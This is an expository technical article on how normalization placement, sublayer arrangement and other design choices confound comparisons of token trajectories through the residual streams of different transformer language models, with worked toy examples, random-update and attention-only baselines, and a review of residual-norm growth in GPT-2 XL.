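# Normalization Placement and Architecture as Confounders in Comparing Residual Stream Dynamics Across Transformers

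## What does it mean to compare how tokens move through different transformers?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and at the end the model uses it to score every possible next token. In most designs, each layer computes a second vector and adds it to the token's vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given depth is the token's state.

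Each layer, or block, has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 blocks, and each token's state has 768 coordinates. The first state is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains. Each block then produces another state, for a total of 13. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) follows tokens through a series of 13 states like this one.

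Joined in order, the thirteen points form the token's path. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) traces the practice of treating depth as time to Ruthotto and Haber, who in 2020 described networks of this additive kind as Euler's method. Euler's method approximates motion governed by dh/dt = f(h) by repeatedly computing the velocity at the current position and moving at that velocity for a short time. A layer that turns h into h + f(h) has the same form, with a time step of one. The analogy is loose because each block has its own weights, so f changes from one block to the next.

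Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, used methods from neuroscience to describe the paths tokens take through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, asked whether reasoning prompts produce more crooked paths than simple prompts do. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tried to tell right answers from wrong ones by the speed and turning of the path. When several models yield similar paths, the cause may be shared engineering rather than language or learning. The models in such comparisons usually have much of their engineering in common, and some of it directly affects the quantities that the researchers measure.

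### Measuring a path

Here hₙ is the state after n blocks, h₀ is the initial state, and L is the number of blocks. Double bars around a vector denote its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A dot between two vectors denotes their dot product.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| State length | ‖hₙ‖ |
| Step, and step length | vₙ = hₙ₊₁ − hₙ, and ‖vₙ‖ |
| Path length | sum of ‖vₙ‖ for n = 0 to L − 1 |
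| Step length divided by state length | ‖vₙ‖ / ‖hₙ‖ |
| Angular step | arccos[ hₙ · hₙ₊₁ / (‖hₙ‖ ‖hₙ₊₁‖) ] |
| Turning angle | arccos[ vₙ₋₁ · vₙ / (‖vₙ₋₁‖ ‖vₙ‖) ] |

The angular step is the angle between two successive states as seen from the origin. Many papers report its cosine, the adjacent-layer cosine similarity, which is 1 when the direction stays the same. The turning angle is the angle between two successive steps, so it needs three states and is undefined at the first block.

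In a toy model with three blocks and two coordinates, a token starts at (3, 0), and the blocks add (0, 4), then (3, 4), then (9, 0).

| After block | State | State length | Step length | Step ÷ previous state | Angular step | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (3, 0) | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 53° | – |
| 2 | (6, 8) | 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0° | 37° |
| 3 | (15, 8) | 17 | 9 | 0.90 | 25° | 53° |

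The path length is 4 + 5 + 9 = 18. Block 2 moves the state by 5 and the path bends by 37°, but the angular step is zero because the block pushes the state outward along the direction it already had. Judged by cosine similarity alone, block 2 would appear to do nothing. Block 3 takes the longest step but has the smallest ratio of step length to state length, because the state is already long by then.

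Papers use conflicting names for these measures. Fernando and Guitchounts call the step length "velocity", as do Damirchi and colleagues, who also call the path length "arc length". "Curvature" is more confusing because it refers to different quantities. Pandey and colleagues use it for the turning angle in radians, while Damirchi and colleagues define "directional curvature" as the cosine of that angle. A perfectly straight path therefore scores 1 under their definition, although they describe higher values as more abrupt turns.

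*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) instead estimates first and second derivatives along the path and puts them into the classical curvature formula, weighting lengths by how strongly each direction affects the token scores. Unlike the turning angle, this curvature depends on scale, so doubling every state in a model halves it. Two papers can therefore both report that curvature falls with depth while measuring unrelated quantities. Their results also depend on where in the block they record the state and whether they average over tokens first.

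### Where the normalization goes

Left to themselves, vectors in a deep stack can grow or shrink out of control, so every transformer rescales them somewhere. The two usual tools are LayerNorm and RMSNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − m) / s + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared coordinates of x)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, g is a vector of gains (one learned multiplier per coordinate), b is a learned offset that some models leave out, and ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication. LayerNorm removes the mean and rescales, while RMSNorm only rescales. With all gains at 1 and no offset, both functions return a vector of length √d regardless of the input's length, where d is the number of coordinates. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so that length is 64.

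What matters for the path is where the designer puts this operation. Let x be the state that enters a sublayer and F the sublayer's own computation, attention or MLP:

- Pre-norm: x + F(Norm(x))
- Post-norm: Norm(x + F(x))
- Peri-norm: x + Norm(F(Norm(x)))
- Output-norm: x + Norm(F(x))

An ordinary block applies its sublayer equation twice, first for attention and then for the MLP. The name peri-norm comes from *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose full recipe also normalizes the first and last states. Other engineers call the same sublayer equation sandwich norm.

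Under pre-norm, the sublayer receives a vector of standard size, but nothing limits the size of what it adds. The step is exactly the update, the vector that the sublayer adds, and the state's length can drift anywhere. Models such as Llama 3 normalize the state once more after the last block, before scoring tokens. Peri-norm and output-norm also do not normalize the running sum, but they fix the length of each update, up to the gains. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Trinity Large, a 2026 open model from Arcee AI, uses this. Its gains start at 1 on the way into a sublayer and at 1/√L on the way out, so that a deeper model begins training with smaller updates.

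Post-norm differs from the other placements because it normalizes the sum itself, so the step no longer equals the update and the Euler picture needs a correction each time. In the toy path, passing each of the four states through RMSNorm with gains of 1 gives every state a length of √2, about 1.41, and reduces the path length from 18 to 1.88. The angular steps remain 53°, 0° and 25°. The second step now has zero length, so the two turning angles around it are undefined. This is only a rescaled record of the same path, since a real post-norm model would feed the rescaled state into its next sublayer and compute different updates from there. Still, the example separates the measures fairly well, because rescaling changes the measures built on length but not the angular step.

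A mistake about where a model normalizes can spoil a measurement without any visible sign. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tries to rebuild the attention update in these models from the contributions of individual heads. An exact reconstruction would give a value of 1. The result was 3.05 without the output normalization and 0.9999 with it. Llama 3.1, which is pre-norm, gave 1.0008 without any such correction.

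The parallel block changes the arrangement of the sublayers and leaves open where the normalization goes. Both sublayers work from the same incoming state, and the block adds their outputs together:

x + Attention(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x))

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, ran the attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel for speed. A model spread over many chips then has to synchronize them only once per block instead of twice, and they cite a 15% throughput gain from an earlier codebase. They meant to feed both sublayers from one shared LayerNorm, but an oversight in the code gave each its own, and they noticed too late in training to restart. Their later small-scale tests found no difference in performance.

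A transformer uses a matrix to turn tokens into starting vectors and a matrix to turn final states into token scores. Designers can tie the embeddings by using the same matrix for both steps, which saves parameters and requires the model to use one set of token vectors for input and output.

The original 2017 Transformer was post-norm. It needed a careful warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero, and deep versions trained badly. In 2020, Xiong and colleagues showed that moving the normalization to the sublayer's input, called pre-norm, gave more stable gradients, which determine how each weight changes. The field switched to pre-norm within a few years. Recent experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest why it has not switched back. They trained each layout on 30 billion tokens. At 400 million parameters, post-norm ended with an evaluation loss of 7.46 against 3.43 for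 pre-norm (lower is better), and at 3.2 billion parameters with 4.43 against 3.20. Better tuning might narrow that gap, but few companies will risk a large training run on it. Large post-norm language models are therefore scarce, which leaves very few to include in comparisons of finished models.

### Which models made which choices

The table below covers the model families that come up most often in this research. The entries for OLMo 2 and Trinity Large follow their developers' reports, which for OLMo 2 is *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025). The other entries draw on work by Kim and colleagues. They also draw on *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) for GPT-2 and Pythia, and on *OLMoE* (2024) for the use of RMSNorm in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A star marks an entry that follows the usual description of the released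 model and that none of these works confirms.

| Model | Normalization placement | Type | Sublayers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | pre-norm | LayerNorm | in series* | tied* |
| BERT | post-norm* | LayerNorm* | in series* | tied* |
| Pythia | pre-norm | LayerNorm | parallel* | untied* |
| Llama 3 | pre-norm | RMSNorm | in series | untied from 8B up* |
| Qwen2.5 | pre-norm* | RMSNorm | in series* | tied in small sizes only* |
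| Qwen3 | pre-norm* | RMSNorm* | in series* | tied in small sizes only* |
| Gemma 2 | peri-norm | RMSNorm | in series | tied* |
| Gemma 3 | peri-norm* | RMSNorm* | in series* | tied* |
| OLMo 2 | output-norm | RMSNorm | in series | untied* |
| Trinity Large | peri-norm | RMSNorm | in series | – |

Four normalization placements, two normalization types and two sublayer arrangements give sixteen possible designs, not counting differences in embeddings. The ten models here cover six of them. None combines LayerNorm with peri-norm or output-norm, or RMSNorm with post-norm. Pythia, the only model with parallel sublayers, also uses LayerNorm, so comparing it with Llama 3 changes both the sublayer arrangement and the normalization type. BERT is the only post-norm model, and it is trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, while the others are trained to predict what comes next. If BERT's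 paths look unusual, its training task is as plausible a cause as its normalization.

Even successive versions from a single laboratory can differ in several design choices at once. Walsh and colleagues list eight design settings for OLMo 2 and its predecessor, OLMo-0424, and six of them changed. The normalization moved from the sublayers' inputs to their outputs, and its type went from a LayerNorm without gains to RMSNorm. The developers also changed the treatment of the queries and keys inside attention, the base frequency of the position code, a penalty term in the training loss and the weight decay on the embeddings. Outside those settings, they changed the tokenizer and the training data. They had good reasons, mostly to do with stability, but a difference in how tokens move through the two models would have at least eight possible causes.

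Published labels are also inconsistent, and a survey that sorted models by them could put OLMo 2 into four different groups. Its developers call its layout "reordered norm". Kim and colleagues class it as peri-norm, although the developers' equations normalize only the output. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* calls it post-normalization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) in effect does the same, because the formula it prints for post-norm is the one for output-norm. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) credits OLMo 2 with a "parallel design". That label may come from what looks like a misprint in the OLMo 2 report, where the second equation feeds the MLP the block's original input instead of the state after attention, as a serial block would.

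Newer designs will make the effects of individual design choices harder to separate. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 as hybrids. Qwen3.5 alternates three layers of an attention substitute that needs less compute with one layer of full attention, and OLMo 3 alternates three layers that see only a nearby window of text with one that sees everything. Because neighbouring blocks differ in kind, a token's path could show a periodic pattern that older models lack. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also complain that companies rarely document which ideas failed and why, so the reasons for a model's combination of design choices are mostly lost. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream by a constant factor and uses learned matrices to mix its parts between layers. A token in that model no longer has a single state vector, so researchers must decide what to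 measure before they can calculate its path length.

### Why agreement among relatives proves little

A confounder is a factor that varies along with the one under study and could by itself produce the observed result. In textbook cases it explains a difference, as when a drug seems to work because the patients who took it were younger. It can also explain agreement, since a trait shared by every member of a sample may be the reason they agree.

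Pandey and colleagues ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama (a 1.1-billion-parameter model with Llama's architecture) and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and computed the cosine similarity between adjacent layers. All three models showed the same three phases. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the blocks, 0.70 to 0.85 through the middle half, and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. They call this structure universal and, describing the three architectures as distinct, suggest that language itself, rather than architectural specifics, drives the shared geometry.

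The three models differ in size, training data, type of normalization and position encoding, but all are pre-norm. Training on language might produce three phases in any transformer, or it might do so only in pre-norm transformers, with post-norm models showing something else. Both hypotheses predict exactly what Pandey and colleagues saw, so their observation doesn't favor either. Testing more pre-norm models would not help. Results from thirty pre-norm families would make a strong case that the pattern is common among pre-norm models, but they would not show whether it depends on normalization placement, because all the models would still have the same placement.

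Their controls do not test the claim about architecture. They ran the prompts through copies of the models with random weights and found a similarity above 0.92 at every layer, with no phases. That is useful evidence that training produces the phases, but testing the claim about architecture would require trained models with a different layout. They warn that three small decoder-only models are too few for strong universality claims, and they call the link to the structure of language suggestive. A smaller reason for caution about the paper's figures is that the caption to a plot of a different measure, the separation of ambiguous words, attributes one of its ratios to "mock data".

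*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* compares Qwen2.5 with OLMo 2 and finds that in the early layers of Qwen2.5 the MLP updates are 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as the attention updates, while in OLMo 2 the two are more even. It attributes this difference to the supposed parallel design. OLMo 2's output normalization is a more likely explanation, provided the comparison used the vectors that the model actually adds to its residual stream. RMSNorm gives both kinds of update the same length up to their gains, so they are roughly balanced in an output-norm model even before training. The two families were also trained on different data with different tokenizers, and a comparison of the finished models alone cannot show how much normalization, data and tokenizer each contribute to the contrast.

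## What would the path look like if the layers had learned nothing?

One way to separate the effects of layout from those of training is to measure how far a trained model's path departs from a no-learning baseline, which is the path the same layout would produce if its updates carried no information about language. If the pre-norm baseline already turns less and less with depth, the same decline in ten trained pre-norm models is weak evidence of anything they learned.

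There are two ways to calculate a baseline path for layers that have learned nothing. The simpler one treats every update as a random vector. The other keeps attention, so tokens still mix, but replaces its learned weights with trivial ones. Both predict that pre-norm paths turn less with depth, but their predictions for post-norm paths differ.

### Length and direction

Write the state as h = rθ, where r is its length and θ is a vector of length 1 that points the same way. An update u then has an outward part, θ · u, along the state, and a sideways part, u⊥ = u − (θ · u)θ, at right angles to it. If depth were continuous and u were the velocity of the state, differentiating h = rθ would give

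dh/dt = u = (dr/dt) θ + r (dθ/dt)

Because θ always has length 1, it can only move at right angles to itself. The first term on the right must therefore match the outward part of u, and the second must match the sideways part:

dr/dt = θ · u

dθ/dt = u⊥ / r

So the direction changes at a rate equal to the sideways part of the update divided by the state's length. The same sideways push turns a state of length 10 half as fast as a state of length 5. Real layers take finite steps, for which trigonometry gives an exact version:

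tan(angular step) = ‖u⊥‖ / (r + θ · u)

In the earlier toy path, block 3 started at (6, 8), with length 10, and added (9, 0). The outward part of that update is 5.4 and the sideways part is 7.2, so the tangent of the angle is 7.2/(10 + 5.4) and the angle is 25°, as before.

A small angular step in a late layer can therefore mean that the layer's update is small, that the update points mostly along the current residual state, or that the state's norm has grown large. Cosine similarity between the states at adjacent layers doesn't distinguish these cases.

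### Random updates under pre-norm

Suppose the initial state and every update have length 1, and all of them are at right angles to one another. Independent random vectors in high dimensions come close to meeting the right-angle condition, because the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 coordinates, that cosine is 0.036, which corresponds to an angle about two degrees away from a right angle.

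By Pythagoras, the squared length after n updates is 1 + n, so the length grows as the square root of depth. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, reach the same square root by adding up independent unit-length contributions. Step number k starts from a state of length √k, and its update is entirely sideways, so

tan(angular step k) = 1/√k

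| Step | Pre-norm length before the step | Pre-norm angular step | Pre-norm cosine | Post-norm angular step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 45.0° | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 1.41 | 35.3° | 0.82 | 45° |
| 5 | 2.24 | 24.1° | 0.91 | 45° |
| 10 | 3.16 | 17.5° | 0.95 | 45° |
| 32 | 5.66 | 10.0° | 0.98 | 45° |

In this calculation, late layers are as active as early ones because every update has the same length and is equally random. The cosine similarity still rises from 0.71 to 0.98. The turning angle stays at 90° because under pre-norm each step is the update itself, and successive updates are at right angles.

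### Random updates under post-norm

If each layer now normalizes the sum, every angular step is 45°. The states and updates again have length 1, and each update is at right angles to everything before it. (RMSNorm would give the states length √d, but scaling the updates by the same factor leaves the angles unchanged.) The sum x + a has length √2, so the next state is (x + a)/√2, which is at 45° to x. This state also has length 1, so the same calculation applies at every later layer.

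The turning angle takes a little more work. Call three successive states x₀, x₁ and x₂. Neighbouring states have dot product 1/√2, about 0.707. The dot product of x₀ and x₂ is 0.5, because the second update adds nothing along x₀ and the normalization shrinks what was there. For the two steps,

(x₁ − x₀) · (x₂ − x₁) = 0.707 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.707 = −0.086

Each step has squared length 2 − 2 × 0.707 = 0.586. The cosine of the turning angle is therefore −0.086/0.586 = −0.146, and the angle is about 98°. The eight degrees above 90° come from the rescaling, which pulls the state back toward the origin after every update. Because random updates produce this angle, turning angles slightly above 90° in a post-norm model do not by themselves show that each layer partly undoes the work of the one before.

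The state also moves away from its starting point faster under post-norm. After ten random steps, the cosine between the current and initial states is 0.03, compared with 0.30 under pre-norm. Post-norm divides every earlier contribution by √2 at each step, while a pre-norm state is an evenly weighted sum of everything added so far.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, made essentially this calculation with variances. They asked what share of a sublayer's output variance comes from its own update. With equal-sized updates at initialization, the share at sublayer i is 1/i under pre-norm and constant under post-norm. For updates at right angles to the state, the share is the squared sine of the angular step. (The table's first row gives 1/2 instead of 1 because it also counts the initial state.)

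If the shares are right, a small random change to all the weights should disturb the final output in proportion to the sum of the shares across layers, which grows as log N for N pre-norm layers and as N for post-norm layers. They tested this at initialization, and both predictions fitted with an R² of 0.99. The fit weakened to 0.75 when they replaced the random changes with real optimizer updates. In six-layer translation models, training moved the layers away from the baseline. Each pre-norm layer came to depend more on its own update than it had at the start, though still less than a post-norm layer did.

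### How much depends on the assumptions

The pre-norm figures are for an initial state as long as each update. If each update is a quarter as long as the initial state, the angular step is 14.0° at the first step, 11.3° at the tenth and 8.3° at the thirty-second. If each update is four times as long, the angular steps are 76.0°, 18.4° and 10.2°. The size of the embeddings therefore affects the early part of the curve much more than the late part.

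Short initial updates may explain why the random-weight copies that Pandey and colleagues ran had a cosine similarity above 0.92 at every layer, while the table starts at 0.71. A perpendicular update about 0.43 times as long as the state turns it by 23°, which gives a cosine of 0.92. Their control doesn't test this explanation.

Under post-norm, the angular step stays constant for any fixed ratio of update length to state length. The 45° value depends on that ratio and on how often the state is recorded. Updates half as long as the state give a step of 27° and a turning angle of 93°. A block that normalizes after attention and again after the MLP makes two 45° moves in unrelated directions, so a researcher who records only once per block would measure a step of 60° and a turning angle of about 104°.

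Under pre-norm, the most fragile assumption is that updates are unrelated to one another. Thirty-two unit updates at right angles add up to a vector of length 5.7. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.1, the sum has length 11.5, but the turning angle only falls from 90° to 84°. A weak drift common to all layers can therefore double the length of the state while the path still looks like a random walk from one step to the next. Franke and colleagues find longer states in the deeper layers of a trained GPT-style model, but length alone doesn't show whether a drift is accumulating or the updates themselves are getting longer.

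Independence has some theoretical support for untrained networks. *Sliding Networks* (2026) derives that, in the limit where width and depth grow together, the path at initialization becomes a Gaussian random walk with independent increments. The baseline also assumes that normalization only rescales the state, but LayerNorm's mean subtraction and unequal learned gains would both change the direction of a post-norm state.

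### Attention with nothing learned

Random updates ignore the fact that attention builds each token's update out of other tokens. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, analyse a simplified transformer that keeps this feature. It has attention but no MLP, and depth is a continuous variable t. Each of n tokens has a direction θⱼ, and attention gives it a weighted average over all the tokens:

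Aⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ V θₖ, with wⱼₖ proportional to exp(β Qθⱼ · Kθₖ)

Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, and the value matrix determines what they pass on. The number β controls how sharply attention favours the best matches. One equation then covers every layout:

dθⱼ/dt = (sideways part of Aⱼ) / sⱼ

This is the earlier equation for direction, with a speed factor sⱼ in place of the length. Post-norm holds the length at 1, so its factor is 1. Pre-norm lets the length vary, so its factor is the length. Peri-norm also divides the update by the update's length, so its factor also includes ‖A‖.

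| Layout | Speed factor s | Rate of change of length |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 1 | 0 |
| Pre-norm | r | θ · A |
| Peri-norm | r‖A‖ | θ · A / ‖A‖ |
| Mix-LN | 1 up to a chosen depth, then r | 0, then θ · A |
| nGPT | ‖A‖/α | 0 |
| Square-root scaling | √(t + 1) | 0 |

Mix-LN switches from post-norm to pre-norm partway through the layers. The normalized transformer, nGPT, normalizes both the update and the new state, with a learned step size α. Square-root scaling is post-norm with updates that shrink as depth increases. Output-norm, which OLMo 2 uses, is missing. It would not fit the equation directly because its sublayers work from the raw state, including its length.

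The clustering theorem in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* describes tokens' behavior at unlimited depth when Q, K and V are all the identity matrix, so that tokens attend most to tokens pointing the same way and copy their directions unchanged. The proof also covers V = QᵀK = KᵀQ. Under post-norm, nGPT and square-root scaling, tokens that start in uniformly random directions all converge to a single direction with probability 1. For pre-norm, peri-norm and Mix-LN, the tokens start as Gaussian vectors, and the theorem shows only that either they all converge or the growth rate of some token's length keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero. Under pre-norm and peri-norm, the second possibility cannot occur when there are fewer than e^β tokens, which for β = 5 means at most 148.

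Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes how tokens first gather into several groups that can persist for a time exponential in β before they merge. A 32-layer network is far from unlimited depth and may well end before the groups merge. For real networks, the speed of clustering is therefore more informative than its endpoint.

### Early and late speeds

To calculate speeds, Karagodin and colleagues start n tokens at right angles to one another, all with length r₀, and keep Q, K and V equal to the identity. By symmetry, every pair of tokens then has the same cosine γ at any depth, so the rate at which γ rises measures the speed of clustering. The late speeds below omit constant multipliers, and α is constant.

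| Layout | Speed at the start | Speed at great depth |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 2/(e^β + n − 1) | e^(−2t) |
| Pre-norm | 2/[r₀(e^β + n − 1)] | 1/t³ |
| Peri-norm | 2/[r₀√(e^(2β) + n − 1)] | 1/t³ |
| Mix-LN | 2/(e^β + n − 1) | 1/t³ |
| nGPT | 2α/√(e^(2β) + n − 1) | e^(−2αt) |
| Square-root scaling | 2/(e^β + n − 1) | e^(−4√t)/√t |

With β = 5, 256 tokens and r₀ = 1, the starting speed is 0.0050 for pre-norm and post-norm and 0.0134 for peri-norm. Peri-norm is faster because attention averages many unrelated directions, which gives a short vector, and peri-norm rescales that vector to length 1. The gap widens when attention is less sharp. At β = 1, the average of 256 orthogonal tokens has length 0.06. Adding it once to a state of length 1 turns the state by 3.5°, while adding the normalized version turns it by 40°.

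The late speeds follow from a short argument. Let ε = 1 − γ be the remaining distance from perfect agreement. Once the tokens nearly agree, the equation reduces to

dε/dt ≈ −2ε/s

Under post-norm, s = 1, so ε shrinks as e^(−2t). Under pre-norm, the updates now point almost exactly along the state, so the length grows as t and dε/dt ≈ −2ε/t. This makes ε proportional to 1/t² and its rate of change proportional to 1/t³. Rigollet gives the same two decay laws for ε. Peri-norm eventually follows the same equation as pre-norm because ‖A‖ approaches 1. For nGPT with constant α, s approaches 1/α and the decay is exponential.

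The paper is inconsistent about which layouts slow polynomially. Its discussion of the theorem lists pre-norm, Mix-LN and nGPT with constant α, but the theorem's table lists pre-norm, Mix-LN and peri-norm. The derivation supports the table.

A second theorem does not require a perfectly symmetric start and allows more general Q and K, with V still the identity. The same difference between post-norm and pre-norm holds, but only for tokens that already lie in a narrow cone. For 256 tokens and β = 5, every pair of tokens must be within about 0.006° of each other.

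These speeds describe how fast two tokens approach each other, but path studies usually follow one token from layer to layer. The same equations also give that token's angular step. Near agreement, the sideways part of A is proportional to √ε, so the angular step falls as e^(−t) under post-norm and as 1/t² under pre-norm. With random updates, it stayed constant under post-norm and fell as 1/√t under pre-norm. The results differ because random layers keep adding new sideways directions, while repeated averaging removes them. A post-norm model whose late layers barely turn the state would thus differ sharply from the random baseline but match the averaging one. A researcher who measures only one token's path could not tell which baseline to use. Measuring the cosines between tokens would help, since averaging drives them toward 1.

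### Does it hold with random weights?

Karagodin and colleagues checked the theory by simulating attention with random weight matrices instead of identity matrices. Their main experiment used a single attention head and 128 tokens with 512 coordinates each, averaged over 100,000 runs. At first, the tokens moved together faster under peri-norm and nGPT. Later, they collapsed faster under post-norm and nGPT than under pre-norm and peri-norm, as the theory predicts. Karagodin and colleagues also varied the dimension and β, drew new weights at every layer in some runs, and tried a 12-head configuration modelled on GPT-2.

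The simulations support the ranking of the layouts more than the exact rates. With random weights, the length of a pre-norm state grows as √t, whereas in the theory it grows as t, as Karagodin and colleagues acknowledge. Using √t in the equation for ε would give a decay of e^(−4√t), much faster than 1/t². The polynomial law thus depends on updates that line up with the state, which identity value matrices guarantee but random ones do not.

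Neither the theory nor the simulations include an MLP, which is a serious omission for a theory of convergence because an MLP could push apart tokens that attention has drawn together. The theory also lets every token attend to every other, whereas GPT-style models let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token in such a model attends only to itself, so with identity value matrices its direction would never change. The results also cover only the start and the far end of depth, not the middle, where most layers of a real model may lie.

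So neither calculation can replace running an untrained copy of the model. The choice of initialization still matters in such a run. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 156 untrained runs, most of which drifted toward collapse or noise depending on the scale of their random weights.

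## Does the growth of the state's length with depth come from pre-norm or from training?

Under pre-norm, random updates of equal length would make the length of a token's state grow as the square root of depth, even without training. The state also grows in trained pre-norm models, but usually along a different curve. Comparing the two curves helps separate the effect of pre-norm from the effect of training.

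Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 blocks. The state's length grew by about 4.5% per block between blocks 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. The table compares this with two hypothetical paths in which every update is as long as the initial state. The updates are at right angles to the state on one path and point in the same direction as the state on the other.

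| | Block 5 to 6 | Block 20 to 21 | Block 40 to 41 | Total, 5 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates, right angles | 8.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.6× |
| Equal updates, same direction | 16.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 7.0× |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.9× |

On both hypothetical paths, the percentage increase in length falls with depth, because a fixed addition is a smaller share of a longer state. GPT-2 XL's total growth lies between theirs, so measuring only the first and last states would reveal nothing unusual. However, its percentage increase stays constant, and this needs explaining. Updates of equal length could produce this for a while by aligning more and more closely with the state. But Heimersheim and Turner measured the attention and MLP updates and found that both grew at about the same rate as the state, although the attention updates grew more slowly from around block 30.

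They compared GPT-2, Meta's OPT, and GPT-Neo and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. In most of these models, the state's length grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew faster than exponentially in the smallest models, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 Small, and fell near the end of the network in some of the EleutherAI models. The averages exclude the first token, whose length followed a different, irregular curve.

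### Longer updates from inputs of the same size

LayerNorm gives every sublayer in GPT-2 XL an input of standard length, so a sublayer can't write a longer update simply because the state is longer. Heimersheim and Turner considered two other reasons updates might grow with depth. Later layers might have larger weights or gains, or some property of the state, such as the number of features present, might survive normalization and make the output longer. In their toy example, two inputs have the same length, but one contains one feature and the other two. A saturating activation function turns them into outputs of length 1 and about 1.4.

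To find out why the state's length grows with depth, researchers examined the weights and fed random inputs of a standard size to each layer. If the outputs still grow with depth, the growth must be built into the layers.

Each of the 25 heads in a GPT-2 XL attention sublayer has a matrix that converts what the head reads into what it writes. The overall size of these matrices rose with depth at about the same rate as the attention updates. With random inputs, the MLP outputs also grew at the right rate, but only from block 30 to block 43. Both results favour larger weights as the explanation for the growth.

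The match is far from exact, though. Random inputs produced attention outputs about five times as long as real states did, and activated about four times as many MLP neurons. None of the MLP's weight matrices grew at the expected rate when measured separately, but the share of active neurons rose exponentially from block 5 to about block 20, even for random inputs. At least some of the growth therefore comes from how an MLP's parts work together, which can't be seen by measuring the size of any one matrix.

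The lengths also show that the updates are not independent of the state. To lengthen the state by 4.5%, an update must be 30% as long as the state if it is at right angles to it, but only 4.5% as long if it points in the same direction. GPT-2 XL's updates were much shorter than 30% of the state's length, but they would have caused far more growth if they had pointed entirely in the state's direction. They must therefore point partly in that direction, which random updates would not do.

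### Is it easier to overshadow than to erase?

Heimersheim and Turner suggest that growth helps the model discard old information. To erase a feature, a sublayer must write a vector of equal length in the opposite direction. But the sublayer reads only the normalized state, so the old vector's length is hard to determine. It is simpler for each block to write new features 4.5% larger than the block before. At that rate, a feature written only once loses half its relative size in about 16 blocks.

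The fall in length in some EleutherAI models fits this account poorly, because it means that some layers cancel part of the state. Heimersheim and Turner proposed that these models may have learned to predict the scale that LayerNorm removes. A commenter suggested that the drops might instead be a side effect of fitting the output matrix, since they came only in the last two layers, just before the model scores tokens, and Pythia uses a different tokenizer from GPT-2. The commenter conceded that a similar disturbance should then appear in the first layer, where the plots showed little sign of one.

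Other commenters looked for causes in training. One argued from neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks, that gradient descent mostly changes the last layer and that the effect might fade exponentially toward earlier layers. The commenter offered a supporting simulation but withdrew it when it turned out not to be exponential, while keeping the general idea. Another, Zach Furman, compared the growth to gradients that vanish or explode with depth and predicted that states in post-norm models would shrink exponentially. The authors replied that they expected post-norm states to grow even faster. Furman then withdrew the prediction because the normalization constants fix the length of a post-norm state, and proposed measuring how quickly nearby paths separate.

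The most telling objection came from a reader, who pointed out that the weight measurements show how the growth happens but not much about why it would be useful. The authors agreed and said they could only guess at the reason.

### Training the same model under three layouts

Researchers can't change the layout of those finished models while keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues varied only the layout by training pre-norm, post-norm and peri-norm versions of a Llama-style model from scratch. The models had 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, with 24, 24 and 32 blocks respectively. Each run covered 30 billion tokens, and they repeated every combination of size and layout with five random seeds.

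They then passed 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the models and recorded the variance of the state's coordinates at each depth. If the coordinates average about zero, their variance is the squared length divided by the number of coordinates. Variance therefore grows linearly with depth if length grows as the square root of depth.

| Layout | Variance with depth before training | Variance with depth after training |
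|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | about constant | about constant |
| Pre-norm | roughly linear | exponential |
| Peri-norm | – | moderate growth |

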